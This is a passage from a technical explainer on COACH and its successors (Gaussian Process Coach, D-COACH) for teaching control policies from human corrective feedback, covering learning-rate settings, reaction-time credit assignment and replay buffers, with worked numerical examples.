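The feedback model also takes only the state as input, so after the policy has improved in some state, H(s) still reflects corrections to actions the agent no longer takes there. Wout and colleagues give their feedback model the action as well as the state, and set the step size from the uncertainty of their two Gaussian process models. Uncertainty is high where the teacher has given little feedback, so policy updates are large in states the teacher hasn't corrected and small where the teacher has corrected the action in both directions.

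### The first correction

The published versions of COACH use the same two weight updates but set α differently. In the 2019 listing by Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, the program updates H and then sets α to |H(sₜ₊₁)|. Taken literally, this uses the prediction for the next state, which the program hasn't observed yet, so the subscript may refer to the updated model instead. Wout and colleagues compute H, update its weights and then set α to |H(s)| plus a constant, but they don't make clear whether to recompute H after the update. Celemin and colleagues use the same order with a constant of 0.05. Their line for α equates H, computed before the update, with f·ψ, whose value the update has changed.

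These details matter most at the start, when H is 0 everywhere. Suppose the cart pushes with 0.2 and the teacher presses "more" for the first time, with β = 0.3, e = 0.4 and ‖f‖² = 1.

| When the program reads H | Constant | α | New force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before updating it | None | 0 | 0.20 |
| Before updating it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| After updating it | None | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| After updating it | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

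The first version reads H before the update, so the teacher's first correction doesn't change the force, and the teacher may well conclude that the key is broken. Reading H after the update solves this but causes the same problem elsewhere. If H(s) is −0.43 and the teacher presses "more", the update brings H to 0, and without a constant the force again doesn't change. Wout et al. and Celemin et al. both add the constant to keep α from falling to almost zero.

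The order also matters when the teacher changes direction. If H(s) is 0.8 and the teacher presses "less", α is 0.8 if computed before H is updated and 0.26 if computed after, ignoring the constant. Anyone implementing COACH from the papers has to choose an order. Updating H first and adding a constant seems better, because a change of direction suggests that the policy has just gone too far and needs a smaller step.

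### Allowing for reaction time

The method described so far applies when the state the teacher was correcting is known. When the agent acts several times a second, COACH accounts for late reactions by using a *credit assigner*, taken from TAMER, to divide each correction among recent time steps according to how likely the teacher was to be reacting to each one.

It needs a probability density p(x) for the reaction time x. If a time step began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its credit is

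c = ∫ p(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

and the credits add up to 1. The program then forms a weighted sum of the features from those steps,

f_cred = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

and uses it in place of f when it computes H and updates both models.

For their hill-climbing car, Knox and Stone used time steps of about 0.15 seconds and assumed that every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second over that range. With the same timing, a correction to the cart would get these credits:

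| Time before the key press | Part within 0.2–0.6 seconds | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The most recent action gets no credit, because the teacher couldn't have reacted to it yet. The other three share the correction.

Suppose these three states share no features and each has one feature equal to 1. f_cred is then (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) from oldest to newest, and its squares sum to 0.344. If this is the teacher's first "more", with β = 0.3 and e = 0.4 as before, the updated prediction is 0.3 × 0.344 = 0.103. Adding the constant of 0.05 gives α = 0.153. The force then increases by 0.153 × 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.023 in each of the two older states and by 0.015 in the newest.

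Without the credit assigner, the force in a single state would have increased by 0.14. Dividing the correction among three states makes it much weaker, because smaller features reduce both α and the policy update. But the pole's position usually changes little in half a second, and if the three states had identical features, f_cred would equal f and the force would increase by the full 0.14. The correction is therefore weakened most when the agent passes quickly through very different states.

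The credit assigner assumes that each signal refers to a single moment. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong at times but thought that spreading the credit would limit the damage. Convergent COACH uses a fixed delay, and someone has to choose its length for each task and trainer. The original version used six time steps, or 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* used a single step of just over a second. A fixed delay is simpler, but it assigns the signal to the wrong action whenever the trainer reacts unusually quickly or slowly. This problem disappears if several seconds pass between actions, because the trainer can respond to each one separately.

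### Correcting several action dimensions

COACH started with one-dimensional actions. The doctoral thesis *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018) extended it to several dimensions and to corrections that the teacher expresses in different terms from the policy's actions.

When an action has several dimensions, the teacher gives a separate h for each one, and an h of 0 leaves that dimension unchanged. Each dimension has its own weights in both models, but they all use the same features. A car can therefore adjust its steering slightly in a bend while still making large changes to its speed.

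Correcting each action dimension independently requires no knowledge of the task, but it gives the teacher a lot to do. For a simulated racing car with steering, acceleration and brake, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues let one command change two dimensions.

| Command | What the car should do differently |
| --- | --- |
| Forward | Accelerate more and brake less |
| Back | Accelerate less and brake more |
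| Left | Steer further left and accelerate less |
| Right | Steer further right and accelerate less |

They call this *coupled* training and found that it helped human teachers. It builds in the designer's view that a car should slow down to turn, so a teacher who wants a sharper turn at the same speed has to follow "left" with "forward".

Using a separate sign for each dimension also makes some corrections larger than others. If the error magnitude e is the same in every dimension, correcting two dimensions moves the target by √2·e, about 1.4 times as far as correcting one. *From Action Labels to Sets* instead defines h as a vector of length 1, so the target always moves by e. A vector such as (0.8, 0.6) can also specify a larger change in one dimension than in another, although a teacher would need a more expressive input device than arrow keys to give it.

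### Turning "move left" into motor commands

A teacher watching a robot arm can see that its hand should be further left, but few people could say which joints should turn to move it there. The hand's position is part of the *task space*, and the joint angles or motor commands are part of the *action space*.

One solution is to have the policy choose actions that people understand. The Duckiebot has a separate motor for each of its two wheels and turns left by running the right wheel faster than the left. In their 2019 experiments, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues had the policy output a forward speed and a turning speed, and a fixed formula converted these into wheel commands. The teacher could then correct the turning speed directly.

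If the policy has to output joint angles, the program can translate the correction instead. Celemin and colleagues do this with two standard calculations. *Forward kinematics* gives the hand's position from the joint angles, and *inverse kinematics* finds joint angles that put the hand in a given position. After a correction, the program

1. computes the joint angles q that the policy gives for f_cred
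2. uses forward kinematics to find the hand's position
3. shifts that position by α·h·e
4. uses inverse kinematics to find the joint angles q′ for the new position
5. changes the policy's weights by (q′ − q)f_cred.

The feedback model stays in the task space, so it predicts signals such as "left" and "right", not changes to the joints.

For example, suppose an arm with two one-metre links moves in a vertical plane. The upper link is horizontal and the forearm points straight up, so the hand is 1 metre to the right of the shoulder and 1 metre above it. If α·e is 0.1 metres, "move left" requires the elbow to bend by another 5.5° and the shoulder to turn by only 0.3°. "Move up" requires the shoulder to turn by 5.7° and the elbow to straighten by 6.0°. The same two commands would need different joint changes from a different starting position, which is why correcting the joints directly is unintuitive.

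Inverse kinematics depends on knowing the robot's geometry. Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, replaced it with a model that the robot learns from experience. The robot first takes random actions and learns to predict the state that follows each one. When the teacher gives a correction, the program computes a desired state, s + h·e, with a separate e for each state variable. It samples possible actions, predicts the state each would produce, and picks the action whose predicted state is closest to the desired one. The robot executes that action immediately, and the program trains the policy towards that action.

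The teacher can correct only the variables they understand, such as the position of the pole's tip, and the program ignores the rest when it compares states. The method also works where the arm's geometry isn't enough to predict the effect of a command. In one task, the robot drew letters on a whiteboard with a laser pointer, and the teacher corrected the position of the dot. The learned model predicted where each joint command would put the dot in the camera image.

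Eight people taught a cart-pole agent by correcting its state and by correcting its action, and they rated state corrections about 40% less mentally demanding. Six people who taught a simulated spacecraft to land found the two equally demanding. The method depends on the accuracy of its learned model. In the landing task and a simulated reaching task, prediction errors sometimes produced irregular actions, which the teachers then had to deal with.

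## Setting the two learning rates

The designer of a COACH agent fixes the feedback-model rate β and the error magnitude e, but the policy rate α changes with every correction. How much and how quickly α changes depends on β.

### How β controls the policy rate

Take a single state with one feature, f = 1. Let the program update the feedback model before it reads the prediction, and leave out the added constant for now. The two updates reduce to

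H ← (1 − β)H + βh

a ← a + |H|·h·e

where a is the action in that state. The formulas that follow from these two lines are arithmetic on the published rule, not experimental results.

If H starts at 0 and the teacher gives the same signal n times, then

|H| = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

The COACH experiments with balancing tasks and a robot arm used β = 0.3. At that value, the first five corrections have policy rates of 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. In the long run, COACH falls (1 − β)/β steps, or about 2.3, behind an agent that moves by the full e every time. The teacher has to make up that shortfall again in each new region of the state space.

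If the teacher alternates strictly between "more" and "less", H ends up swinging between x and −x. One update has to turn −x into x, so −(1 − β)x + β = x, which gives

x = β/(2 − β)

or about 0.18 at β = 0.3. Celemin and colleagues write that alternating corrections make |H| tend to zero, but this is only true if β is tiny. At β = 0.3 the steps shrink to 18% of e and stay there.

The oddest behaviour comes after a change of direction. Suppose the teacher has pressed "more" for so long that H is practically 1, and then starts pressing "less". After n presses,

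H = 2(1 − β)ⁿ − 1

which is 0.40, −0.02, −0.31 and −0.52 for the first four at β = 0.3. The first "less" moves the action by 0.4e, but the second moves it by only 0.02e, so the teacher sees a reasonable response followed by almost none. The prediction has to pass through zero on its way from "more" to "less", and COACH takes the same small step there as it would for a teacher who was fine-tuning.

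This table gives the policy rate for several values of β.

| β | First correction | Fifth in the same direction | Strict alternation | Weakest correction after a reversal from H = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 69th, below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 7th, 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 2nd, 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1st, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

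At β = 1 the prediction always equals the latest signal, so α is always 1 and every correction moves the action by exactly e, as it would without the feedback model. If the action starts at 0, the right value is 0.5 and e is 1, the action jumps between 0 and 1 for as long as the teacher keeps correcting it. At β = 0.01 learning starts very slowly. Ten corrections in the same direction move the action by 0.53e in total, compared with 7.7e at β = 0.3.

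### A run towards a known target

Suppose the right action is 1.0, the agent starts at 0, e is 1, β is 0.3, and the teacher is never wrong about the direction.

| Correction | Signal | H after the update | New action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | More | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | More | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| 4 | Less | 0.16 | 1.31 |
| 5 | Less | −0.19 | 1.12 |
| 6 | Less | −0.43 | 0.69 |
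| 7 | More | −0.002 | 0.69 |
| 8 | More | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 9 | More | 0.51 | 1.50 |

After the second correction, the action is 0.19 short of the target, but the next step is 0.66. The rule has this problem in general because H grows as long as the signals agree, so COACH takes its largest step just as the action crosses the target.

After the eighth correction the action is 0.99, and most teachers would stop. If the teacher tries to correct the remaining 0.01, the ninth correction produces the largest error since the first. If the teacher keeps correcting in the same way, the action is only 0.61 after the twentieth correction.

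The steps can't shrink to zero at constant β. If |H| is below β/(2 − β) after one correction, the next signal shifts the prediction enough to bring |H| above that value. So in any two consecutive corrections, at least one has a policy rate of 0.18 or more. The oscillation ends because the teacher stops giving corrections near the target, not because of the rule.

Researchers usually program their simulated teachers to eventually stop giving corrections. Wout and colleagues used a teacher that stops once the action is within a set distance of the target. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used one that gives corrections with a probability that falls exponentially over time, regardless of how good the policy is. A learning curve may flatten under such a teacher partly because the corrections have stopped.

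A constant policy rate does better than COACH in this example. With α fixed at 0.3, the action would go to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and then swing between 0.9 and 1.2, staying within 0.2 of the target. COACH reaches distant targets faster. If the target were 10 instead of 1, COACH would pass it on the 13th correction and the constant rate would pass it on the 34th.

How often an agent has to move its action that far depends on e. In COACH, e starts at half the action range and is then tuned for each task. At the starting value, no target can be more than 2e away, and four corrections in the same direction cover 2.2e, so the feedback model has little time to build up in a single state before the action reaches its limit. The feedback model matters more when e is smaller or the features are small.

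### The size of the features

With many features, the change in the action is proportional to k = ‖f‖², and so is the change in the prediction, whose rate becomes βk instead of β. Feature size therefore enters twice, and the first correction in a new state moves the action by

βk²e

This can make the agent respond very unevenly. Suppose that each of the cart's four variables has bell-shaped features, with centres two standard deviations apart. Then k is about 1.15 when the current state lies exactly on a centre in all four variables, and about 0.29 when it lies midway between centres in all four. At β = 0.3, the first press of "more" raises the force by 0.40e in the first state and by 0.026e in the second, a 15-fold difference unrelated to what the teacher wanted. The added constant of 0.05 reduces the ratio to about 11.

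Dividing f by its length makes k equal to 1 in every state, so the single-state formulas apply to any state the teacher corrects repeatedly. Corrections in neighbouring states still shift both the action and the prediction.

If the features are so large that βk is above 1, the first correction pushes the prediction beyond the signal, so |H| is greater than 1. If βk is above 2, the prediction error grows with every repetition and the model diverges. An unscaled cart position in centimetres could easily push βk above 2.

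### When some of the signals are wrong

Suppose that the action is far below the target and that a share η of the teacher's signals point the wrong way. The average signal is then (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. If β is small, H averages over many signals and settles close to that value, so the policy rate is about 1 − 2η too. The average progress per correction is the step size times the average signal, or about

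e(1 − 2η)²

With 10% of signals wrong, COACH progresses by an average of 0.64e per correction, and with 20% wrong, by 0.36e. An agent that always moved by e would average 0.8e and 0.6e. An unreliable teacher slows COACH down in two ways, because wrong signals cancel some of the right ones and the disagreement between them shrinks every step. The smaller steps also limit the damage from each mistake.

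The estimate fails at β = 0.3 and η = 40%. It gives progress of 0.04e, based on an average H of 0.2, but H now depends mostly on the last few signals and fluctuates widely. The signals have a variance of 4η(1 − η), and the variance of H is β/(2 − β) times that, so H has a standard deviation of 0.41, about twice its mean.

A swing to −0.4 produces the same step as a swing to 0.4, so the average policy rate is about 0.38, not 0.2, and average progress is about 0.17e, four times the estimate. However, two steps in five still go the wrong way, and they average about 0.26e, compared with 0.2e if H changed slowly. The larger steps also make it hard for the action to settle near the target. These figures assume a long series of corrections in one state, all meant to push the action the same way, which is more than most teachers will ever give.

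### Choosing e, β and the added constant

It makes sense to scale the features first, since their size affects everything else, and to set e next. Because e multiplies every step equally, its effect is easy to see. Setting e to half the action range is rather high for precise tasks. *From Action Labels to Sets* uses a small e in its definition of a relative correction.

The precision of the task gives a more principled starting point. Suppose the teacher stays quiet whenever the action is within δ of the right value. That quiet zone is 2δ wide, and a step shorter than 2δ can't jump over it. Under strict alternation the steps are eβ/(2 − β), so e should be no more than

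2δ(2 − β)/β

or about 11δ at β = 0.3. If a car's steering runs from −1 to 1 and the teacher tolerates errors of 0.05, this gives e = 0.57. Moving the steering from one end to the other would then take six corrections, compared with four at half the range. Steps are larger after several signals in the same direction, so the action can still jump over the zone from time to time. If it does so often, e should come down further.

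β changes the pattern of the steps more than their overall size. It only needs to move from 0.3 if no single value of e works. For example, if large changes take about the right number of key presses but fine adjustments are too coarse, lowering e would fix the second problem and spoil the first. Lowering β makes the alternating steps smaller relative to the full step. The cost is a slower start and, after a long series of agreeing signals, a stronger recoil. At β = 0.1 the first correction in the opposite direction still has a policy rate of 0.8, so it may throw the action back across the target.

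The constant is the last value to set. In the run above, Celemin and colleagues' value of 0.05 would have made the seventh correction move the action by 0.05 instead of 0.002, which is small but may be enough for the teacher to notice. The constant should stay well below the alternating rate, β/(2 − β). When β is 0.01, a constant of 0.05 is ten times that rate, so the fine adjustments come almost entirely from the constant.

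| Setting | Symptom if too low | Symptom if too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e | Every large change takes many key presses | The action jumps back and forth over the right value, and the agent moves jerkily |
| β | The first few presses in each new situation do little, and steps stay large after the first change of direction | Fine adjustments are almost as large as the first steps |
| Constant | A press occasionally has no visible effect, especially after a change of direction | Steps hardly shrink when the teacher alternates |

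These symptoms are easier to spot with a simulated teacher than with a person, because people adapt. If one press does too little, a person will press three times and may not realise that the settings are poor.

### Taking the step size from uncertainty

COACH takes small steps both when the teacher is fine-tuning and when nobody has corrected the state before, although the second case needs a large step. Gaussian Process Coach (GPC), a method by Wout and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases.

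A *Gaussian process* fits a function to data and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. GPC uses one for the policy and another for the feedback model. After a correction it computes the step

r = σ_P(s) + σ_H(s, a) + c

where σ_P is the policy's uncertainty in state s, σ_H is the feedback model's uncertainty about action a in that state, and c is a small constant, between 0.01 and 0.05 in their tests. The new target is a + r·h. There is no separate e, because r is already in the units of the action.

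The first correction in an unfamiliar state produces the largest step, whereas in COACH it produces one of the smallest. σ_P then falls because the state now has data. Wout and colleagues describe σ_H as high for consistent feedback and lower for alternating feedback, but this effect is indirect, because the uncertainty of a standard Gaussian process depends on where the data points are, not on whether the signals were +1 or −1. Consistent signals keep moving the action to values the teacher hasn't corrected yet, where uncertainty is still high, while alternating signals move it back among values that already have corrections.

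A setting called the *length-scale* determines the distance over which this works. With the type of function that GPC uses for feedback, and ignoring noise, a single correction removes all uncertainty at that exact state and action. It leaves 80% of the original uncertainty one length-scale away and 99% two length-scales away. If the length-scale is too long, one correction shrinks the next steps too soon.

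Gaussian processes also keep their old data, which can weaken a correction. If the stored action for a state is 0.2 and a correction adds a target of 0.5 for the same state, the model predicts a value between the two. GPC therefore checks σ_P before storing a target. If σ_P is below half the value it would have with no data nearby, the new target replaces the most similar stored one. Otherwise, GPC adds the new target to the data.

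#### Asking for corrections

GPC can also use σ_H to decide when to ask the teacher for help. In demonstration-based learning, an agent can ask whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state, because a single demonstration supplies the right action. One relative correction is rarely enough, so Wout and colleagues have the agent ask when it is uncertain about the action it is taking, even if it knows the state well. Once the teacher has corrected that action in both directions, σ_H drops and the agent asks for help elsewhere.

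They tested this only with a simulated teacher. At each time step, the teacher gave feedback with a probability equal to a small minimum plus a multiple of σ_H. A person might find frequent requests tiring or not have an answer ready, and the researchers call for tests with people.

#### Results on three tasks

Wout and colleagues compared GPC with COACH on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a small spacecraft. A simulated teacher gave feedback in 5% of time steps, and 0%, 10% or 20% of its signals were wrong. One version of GPC needed hand-set weights for the state variables, and the other scaled the variables automatically.

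| Task | GPC compared with COACH |
| --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Learned faster at first, with similar final performance |
| Cart-pole | Better with perfect feedback; the hand-weighted version also coped well with errors, but automatic scaling was more brittle |
| Lunar lander | Performed well, while COACH failed to learn |

The lunar lander result is the most dramatic, but it is probably weak evidence about learning rates, because the researchers attributed COACH's failure to its hand-made grid of features, which took 24 numbers to specify for this task.

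In the more relevant pendulum experiments, Wout and colleagues recorded the average learning rate during training and found that GPC's fell while COACH's didn't. That fits the single-state arithmetic, where alternating corrections can't keep |H| below 0.18 for long. With 20% of signals wrong, GPC's rate fell more gradually, which makes sense because the policy still had large errors to correct.

COACH was noticeably slower to start learning on the cart-pole task. The researchers write that this is "presumably" because its feedback model starts with a reduced learning rate. The formula 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ supports this explanation, since at β = 0.3 the first correction in a new state gets less than a third of the full policy rate. But GPC also differed from COACH in its features and in how it stored data, so the comparison can't confirm the explanation. Running COACH with β = 1 would be a simple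 test, since it removes the initial rate reduction and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

GPC doesn't require the designer to lay out a feature grid, but it still needs tuning. For each task, the designer has to set length-scales and amplitudes for both models, a smoothness parameter for the policy and the constant c. Some of these values varied a great deal between tasks. The feedback model's amplitude, for example, was 0.7 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the cart-pole in the hand-weighted version.

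#### Does the adaptive step explain the improvement?

Wout and colleagues tested what each part of GPC contributed by running four versions on the cart-pole task, with 10% of the signals wrong. Each version either requested corrections when uncertain or received them at random, and either adapted the step size or kept it fixed. They matched the amount of feedback between the versions that requested corrections and those that didn't. The version that both requested corrections and adapted the step size worked best, and the versions with only one of these features beat the version with neither.

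We can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting the step, because the fixed step was also about ten times as large. It was 0.4, while the adaptive steps averaged 0.0386 with active querying and 0.0374 without. One signal in ten was wrong, and each wrong signal does a lot of damage at a step of 0.4. A fixed step of 0.04, which wasn't tested, might therefore have closed much of the gap. It might also have been too slow at the start, when an adaptive rate can take larger steps than its average.

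Step size doesn't explain the benefit of active querying, because both fixed-step versions used 0.4 and the two adaptive versions had almost the same average step size.

#### Four human teachers

Wout and colleagues then had four people aged 20 to 30 teach every algorithm on every task. For each algorithm and task, each person did two practice runs and two recorded runs without knowing which algorithm they were teaching, for a total of eight recorded runs. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, both COACH and GPC reached maximum performance. Their learning curves differed somewhat, but the researchers didn't consider the differences statistically significant with so few runs. On the lunar lander task, COACH again did badly.

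So COACH's weakness on the cart-pole task under a simulated teacher disappeared with human teachers. Wout and colleagues suggest that this is because people anticipate the effect of their feedback and change their strategy. If a correction is too small, they give several in a row. A simulated teacher with a fixed feedback rate doesn't compensate like this, so tests with simulated teachers probably exaggerate how much the step-size rule matters. Eight runs are too few to show that the rule doesn't matter at all, though, and extra key presses are more work for the teacher even when the final score is the same.

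### Which part should learn faster?

COACH's two learners depend on each other. The feedback model sets the size of the policy's steps, and the policy's actions determine which signals the feedback model receives. Actor-critic methods have a similar loop between the actor and the critic. If both learners change quickly, each is adjusting to an outdated version of the other.

The standard theoretical answer is *two-timescale learning*, in which one component learns faster because the other relies on it. In an actor-critic method, the faster component is usually the critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, on the actor's timescale, the critic is then almost stationary and its estimates are approximately right at each step.

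The theory uses two step sizes, a(n) for the slow learner and b(n) for the fast one, which both shrink as the number of updates n grows. Each must add up to infinity over time, so that the learner can travel as far as it needs to. The squares must add up to a finite number, so that random errors average out. And the ratio a(n)/b(n) must go to zero. One pair that *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) gives as an example is

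a(n) = 1/(n + 1) and b(n) = log(n + 2)/(n + 2)

The ratio of the fast step to the slow one grows slowly, from about 4.6 at n = 100 to about 14 at n = 1,000,000.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) summarises the central theorem, which comes from Vivek Borkar. For any fixed setting of the slow learner, the fast one must have a single stable equilibrium, and this equilibrium must change continuously as the slow learner changes. The fast learner then tracks the equilibrium, and the slow one approaches a set of points where its average update is zero.

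*A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) shows what happens if the actor moves too fast. Let the actor's step size shrink like 1/t^σ and the critic's like 1/t^ν, with ν smaller than σ. The critic's average squared error then includes a term proportional to

1/t^(2(σ − ν))

which comes from the actor's drift. For example, take ν = 0.4. If σ is 0.6, this term has fallen to about 0.025 of its initial size after 10,000 steps. If σ is 0.5, so that the two rates are closer together, it is still about 0.16, and it shrinks so slowly that it eventually outweighs the other sources of error.

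The usual order can be reversed, and *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* analyses a method in which the actor learns faster than the critic. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), the usual order imitates policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates each policy before improving it, and the reversed order imitates value iteration, which merges the two steps. The same paper notes that both orders make proofs easier but that practical systems rarely use them, and it studies similar rates for both learners instead. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that two-timescale actor-critic learning can match the theoretical minimum for the amount of data.

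COACH doesn't follow the two-timescale scheme, because its β and e are constant and its two learners move at similar speeds. At β = 0.3, an old signal loses half its weight in the prediction H after two further corrections, and the policy in the worked run passed its target after three. H was still 0.66 when the teacher first needed to say "less".

Slowing the policy down wouldn't bring COACH within the theory in a useful way. If the policy stays at an action below the target, a consistent teacher will say "more" every time, so the prediction H settles at 1. Above the target, it settles at −1. The equilibrium therefore jumps at the target, but the theorem requires it to change continuously. And because |H| is 1 on both sides, the policy's learning rate doesn't depend on the remaining distance. COACH's steps shrink only because the feedback model lags behind a policy that keeps crossing the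 target.

COACH appears to have no published convergence proof. The proofs for Convergent COACH and E-COACH don't carry over, despite the similar names. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges by showing that its average update equals that of REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected return. That argument applies only when feedback measures how good an action was, whereas a correction gives only the direction in which to change the action.

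A proof might be possible for a less decisive teacher. Small errors are hard to see, so the probability p that a real person says "more" may fall gradually towards 50% as the action approaches the right value from below. The prediction for a fixed action settles at 2p − 1. At p = 60% the policy rate would be 0.2, and it would shrink smoothly to zero at the target. The equilibrium would then be continuous, as the theorem requires, but β and e would also have to decrease over time, and the added constant would have to be removed.

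## Training a neural network policy from corrections

The original COACH depends on features that a designer lays out by hand, which is infeasible for camera images. Even a small 64 by 64 greyscale image has 4,096 state variables, so a full grid with only two centres per pixel would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ features.

A Gaussian process avoids the grid by placing centres only at images the agent has already seen, but it still compares images pixel by pixel. Two pictures of the same bend can differ in hundreds of pixels because the car has moved slightly, while pictures of a left-hand and a right-hand bend may both be mostly grass and so match in most pixels. A specialist could write software that measures the car's distance from the edge of the road and gives COACH that number instead of the image. In *Interactive Learning of Temporal Features for Control*, Perez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020)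 see this need for feature engineering as one reason ordinary users can't yet deploy such methods themselves.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues introduced Deep COACH (D-COACH) in 2018. It uses a neural network as the policy. The network computes its own features in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. For images, the early layers are *convolutional*, which means they slide small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to the edge of the road works wherever the edge appears. The later layers turn the result into an action.

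### From a correction to a training label

When the teacher corrects an action a, D-COACH takes the target from the original COACH as a label,

y = a + h·e

and trains the network to output y in that state. One gradient step on the squared error gives

θ ← θ + α·h·e·∇π(s)

where ∇π(s) is the direction in which to change the weights to increase the action. For a weighted sum of features, ∇π(s) is just f, so this is the old COACH update with a constant α.

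A small step changes the action in another state s′ in proportion to ∇π(s)·∇π(s′), which takes the place of f(s)·f(s′). Nobody designs this overlap, and it shifts as the network trains. Correcting the steering in one bend may therefore disturb it on a straight that the car had already mastered. D-COACH counters this with a *replay buffer*, a store of past corrections that it keeps training on:

1. Observe the state s and execute a = π(s).
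2. If the teacher gives a correction, compute y and take a gradient step on the pair (s, y).
3. Take another step on a batch of N pairs drawn from the buffer.
4. Add (s, y) to the buffer, and delete the oldest pair if there are now more than K.
5. Every b time steps, train on another batch of N pairs, whether or not the teacher has said anything.

The immediate step lets the teacher see an effect straight away. Most of the training comes from the batches, though. If the buffer is full, the program samples it evenly and the teacher corrects a fraction p of time steps, each correction gets replayed about

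N(1 + 1/(pb))

times before the program deletes it. K cancels out, because a larger buffer keeps each pair for longer but draws it less often.

### What replaces the feedback model

D-COACH has no feedback model. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that the buffer replaces it, since both use past corrections to modify the effect of new ones.

Suppose the cart pushes with 0.2, the teacher presses "more", and e is 1, so the label is 1.2. Later the cart pushes with 0.9 in the same state and the teacher presses "less", so the label is −0.1. A network trained on both labels minimizes squared error by outputting their average, 0.55, so conflicting corrections move the action to a value between the two labels. If the teacher had pressed "more" again, the second label would have been 1.9, and the network's output would have kept increasing.

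This moderation is cruder than COACH's, because D-COACH uses the same e and learning rate everywhere instead of a separate step size for each state. The immediate step doesn't shrink when the teacher starts alternating. But the first correction in a new state has its full effect, which wasn't true of COACH.

Gaussian Process Coach keeps a separate step size for each state but does not use a neural network. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a feedback model that predicts both the direction and the size of the error, whereas COACH's feedback model never supplies a direction. CueLearner can therefore apply what it has learned in new states without more feedback from the teacher.

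### Choosing the settings

The error magnitude e scales the immediate step. It also determines how far a single correction can eventually move the action, because replay repeatedly pulls the action towards the stored label. In 2018, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues set e to 1. In their car-racing task, steering runs from −1 to 1 and acceleration and brake from 0 to 1, so an e of 1 is half the steering range and the entire range of the pedals. Many labels must have fallen outside the range of possible actions.

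In *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, López Bosque (2021) tested e values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on three simulated robot-arm tasks: sliding a puck into a goal, opening a drawer and pressing a button. D-COACH did worst with 0.01, most clearly on the puck task. With such a small e, the teacher has to give many more corrections to reach the right action, and these fill the buffer and push out older ones.

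If the buffer size K is too small, the network fits the most recent stretch of driving and forgets the rest, a weakness of neural networks known as *catastrophic forgetting*. If K is too large, the buffer fills up with corrections that were right for an earlier policy but may now be wrong. K mattered less than e in López Bosque's tests, which compared buffers that held 10%, 50% and 100% of all the corrections in a run. On the puck task, the smallest buffer finished slightly ahead and the largest slightly behind. On the button task, the size made no visible difference.

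The batch size N and the update interval b determine how much the program trains on each correction. The last column of this table gives the result of the replay formula for a teacher who corrects 5% of time steps.

| Experiment | K | N | b | Replays per correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole, 2018 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| Car racing, 2018 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 300 |
| Driving tasks, 2019 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

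All three come from Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, and their spread suggests that the method works with a wide range of settings. López Bosque used batches of 20, also every 10 steps. *From Action Labels to Sets* used batches of 32 every 5 steps and added 500 training steps at the end of each episode. More replay lets the policy learn more from each key press, but it also fits the policy more closely to labels that were only rough guesses.

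#### One key press, several actions

The last choice is whether one command should change several action dimensions. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used this coupled training when people taught the racing car. Their "left" key, for example, meant both "steer further left" and "accelerate less".

Suppose the car's steering is 0.2, its acceleration is 0.5 and its brake is 0. Negative steering values mean left in this task, so with e = 1, pressing "left" lowers both steering and acceleration by 1 and produces the label (−0.8, −0.5, 0). A simulated teacher doesn't need these combinations, because it can compare all three dimensions with its own policy at every time step.

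A command has h = 0 for any dimension it doesn't correct. The original COACH leaves the weights for such a dimension unchanged. In D-COACH as published, the label covers the whole action, so it also stores the value the agent happened to use for that dimension. The label above, for example, includes "brake 0". If the teacher later presses "back" to make the car brake in that bend, replaying the old "left" correction will pull the brake back towards 0. The stored values are also useful, because the three outputs share most of the network's weights and these values help to stop the brake from drifting when only the steering needs to change. But someone who finds that one dimension isn't being learned could try leaving uncorrected dimensions out of the loss.

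### The 2018 experiments

A person can't give enough corrections to train a convolutional network from scratch, so the 2018 version learned its image features beforehand with an *autoencoder*. This is a pair of networks in which an *encoder* compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a *decoder* rebuilds the image from them. If the rebuilt image is close to the original, the list must contain most of what was in the picture. The researchers recorded a set of images, trained the autoencoder on them and froze the encoder. The teacher's corrections then trained only the layers after the encoder.

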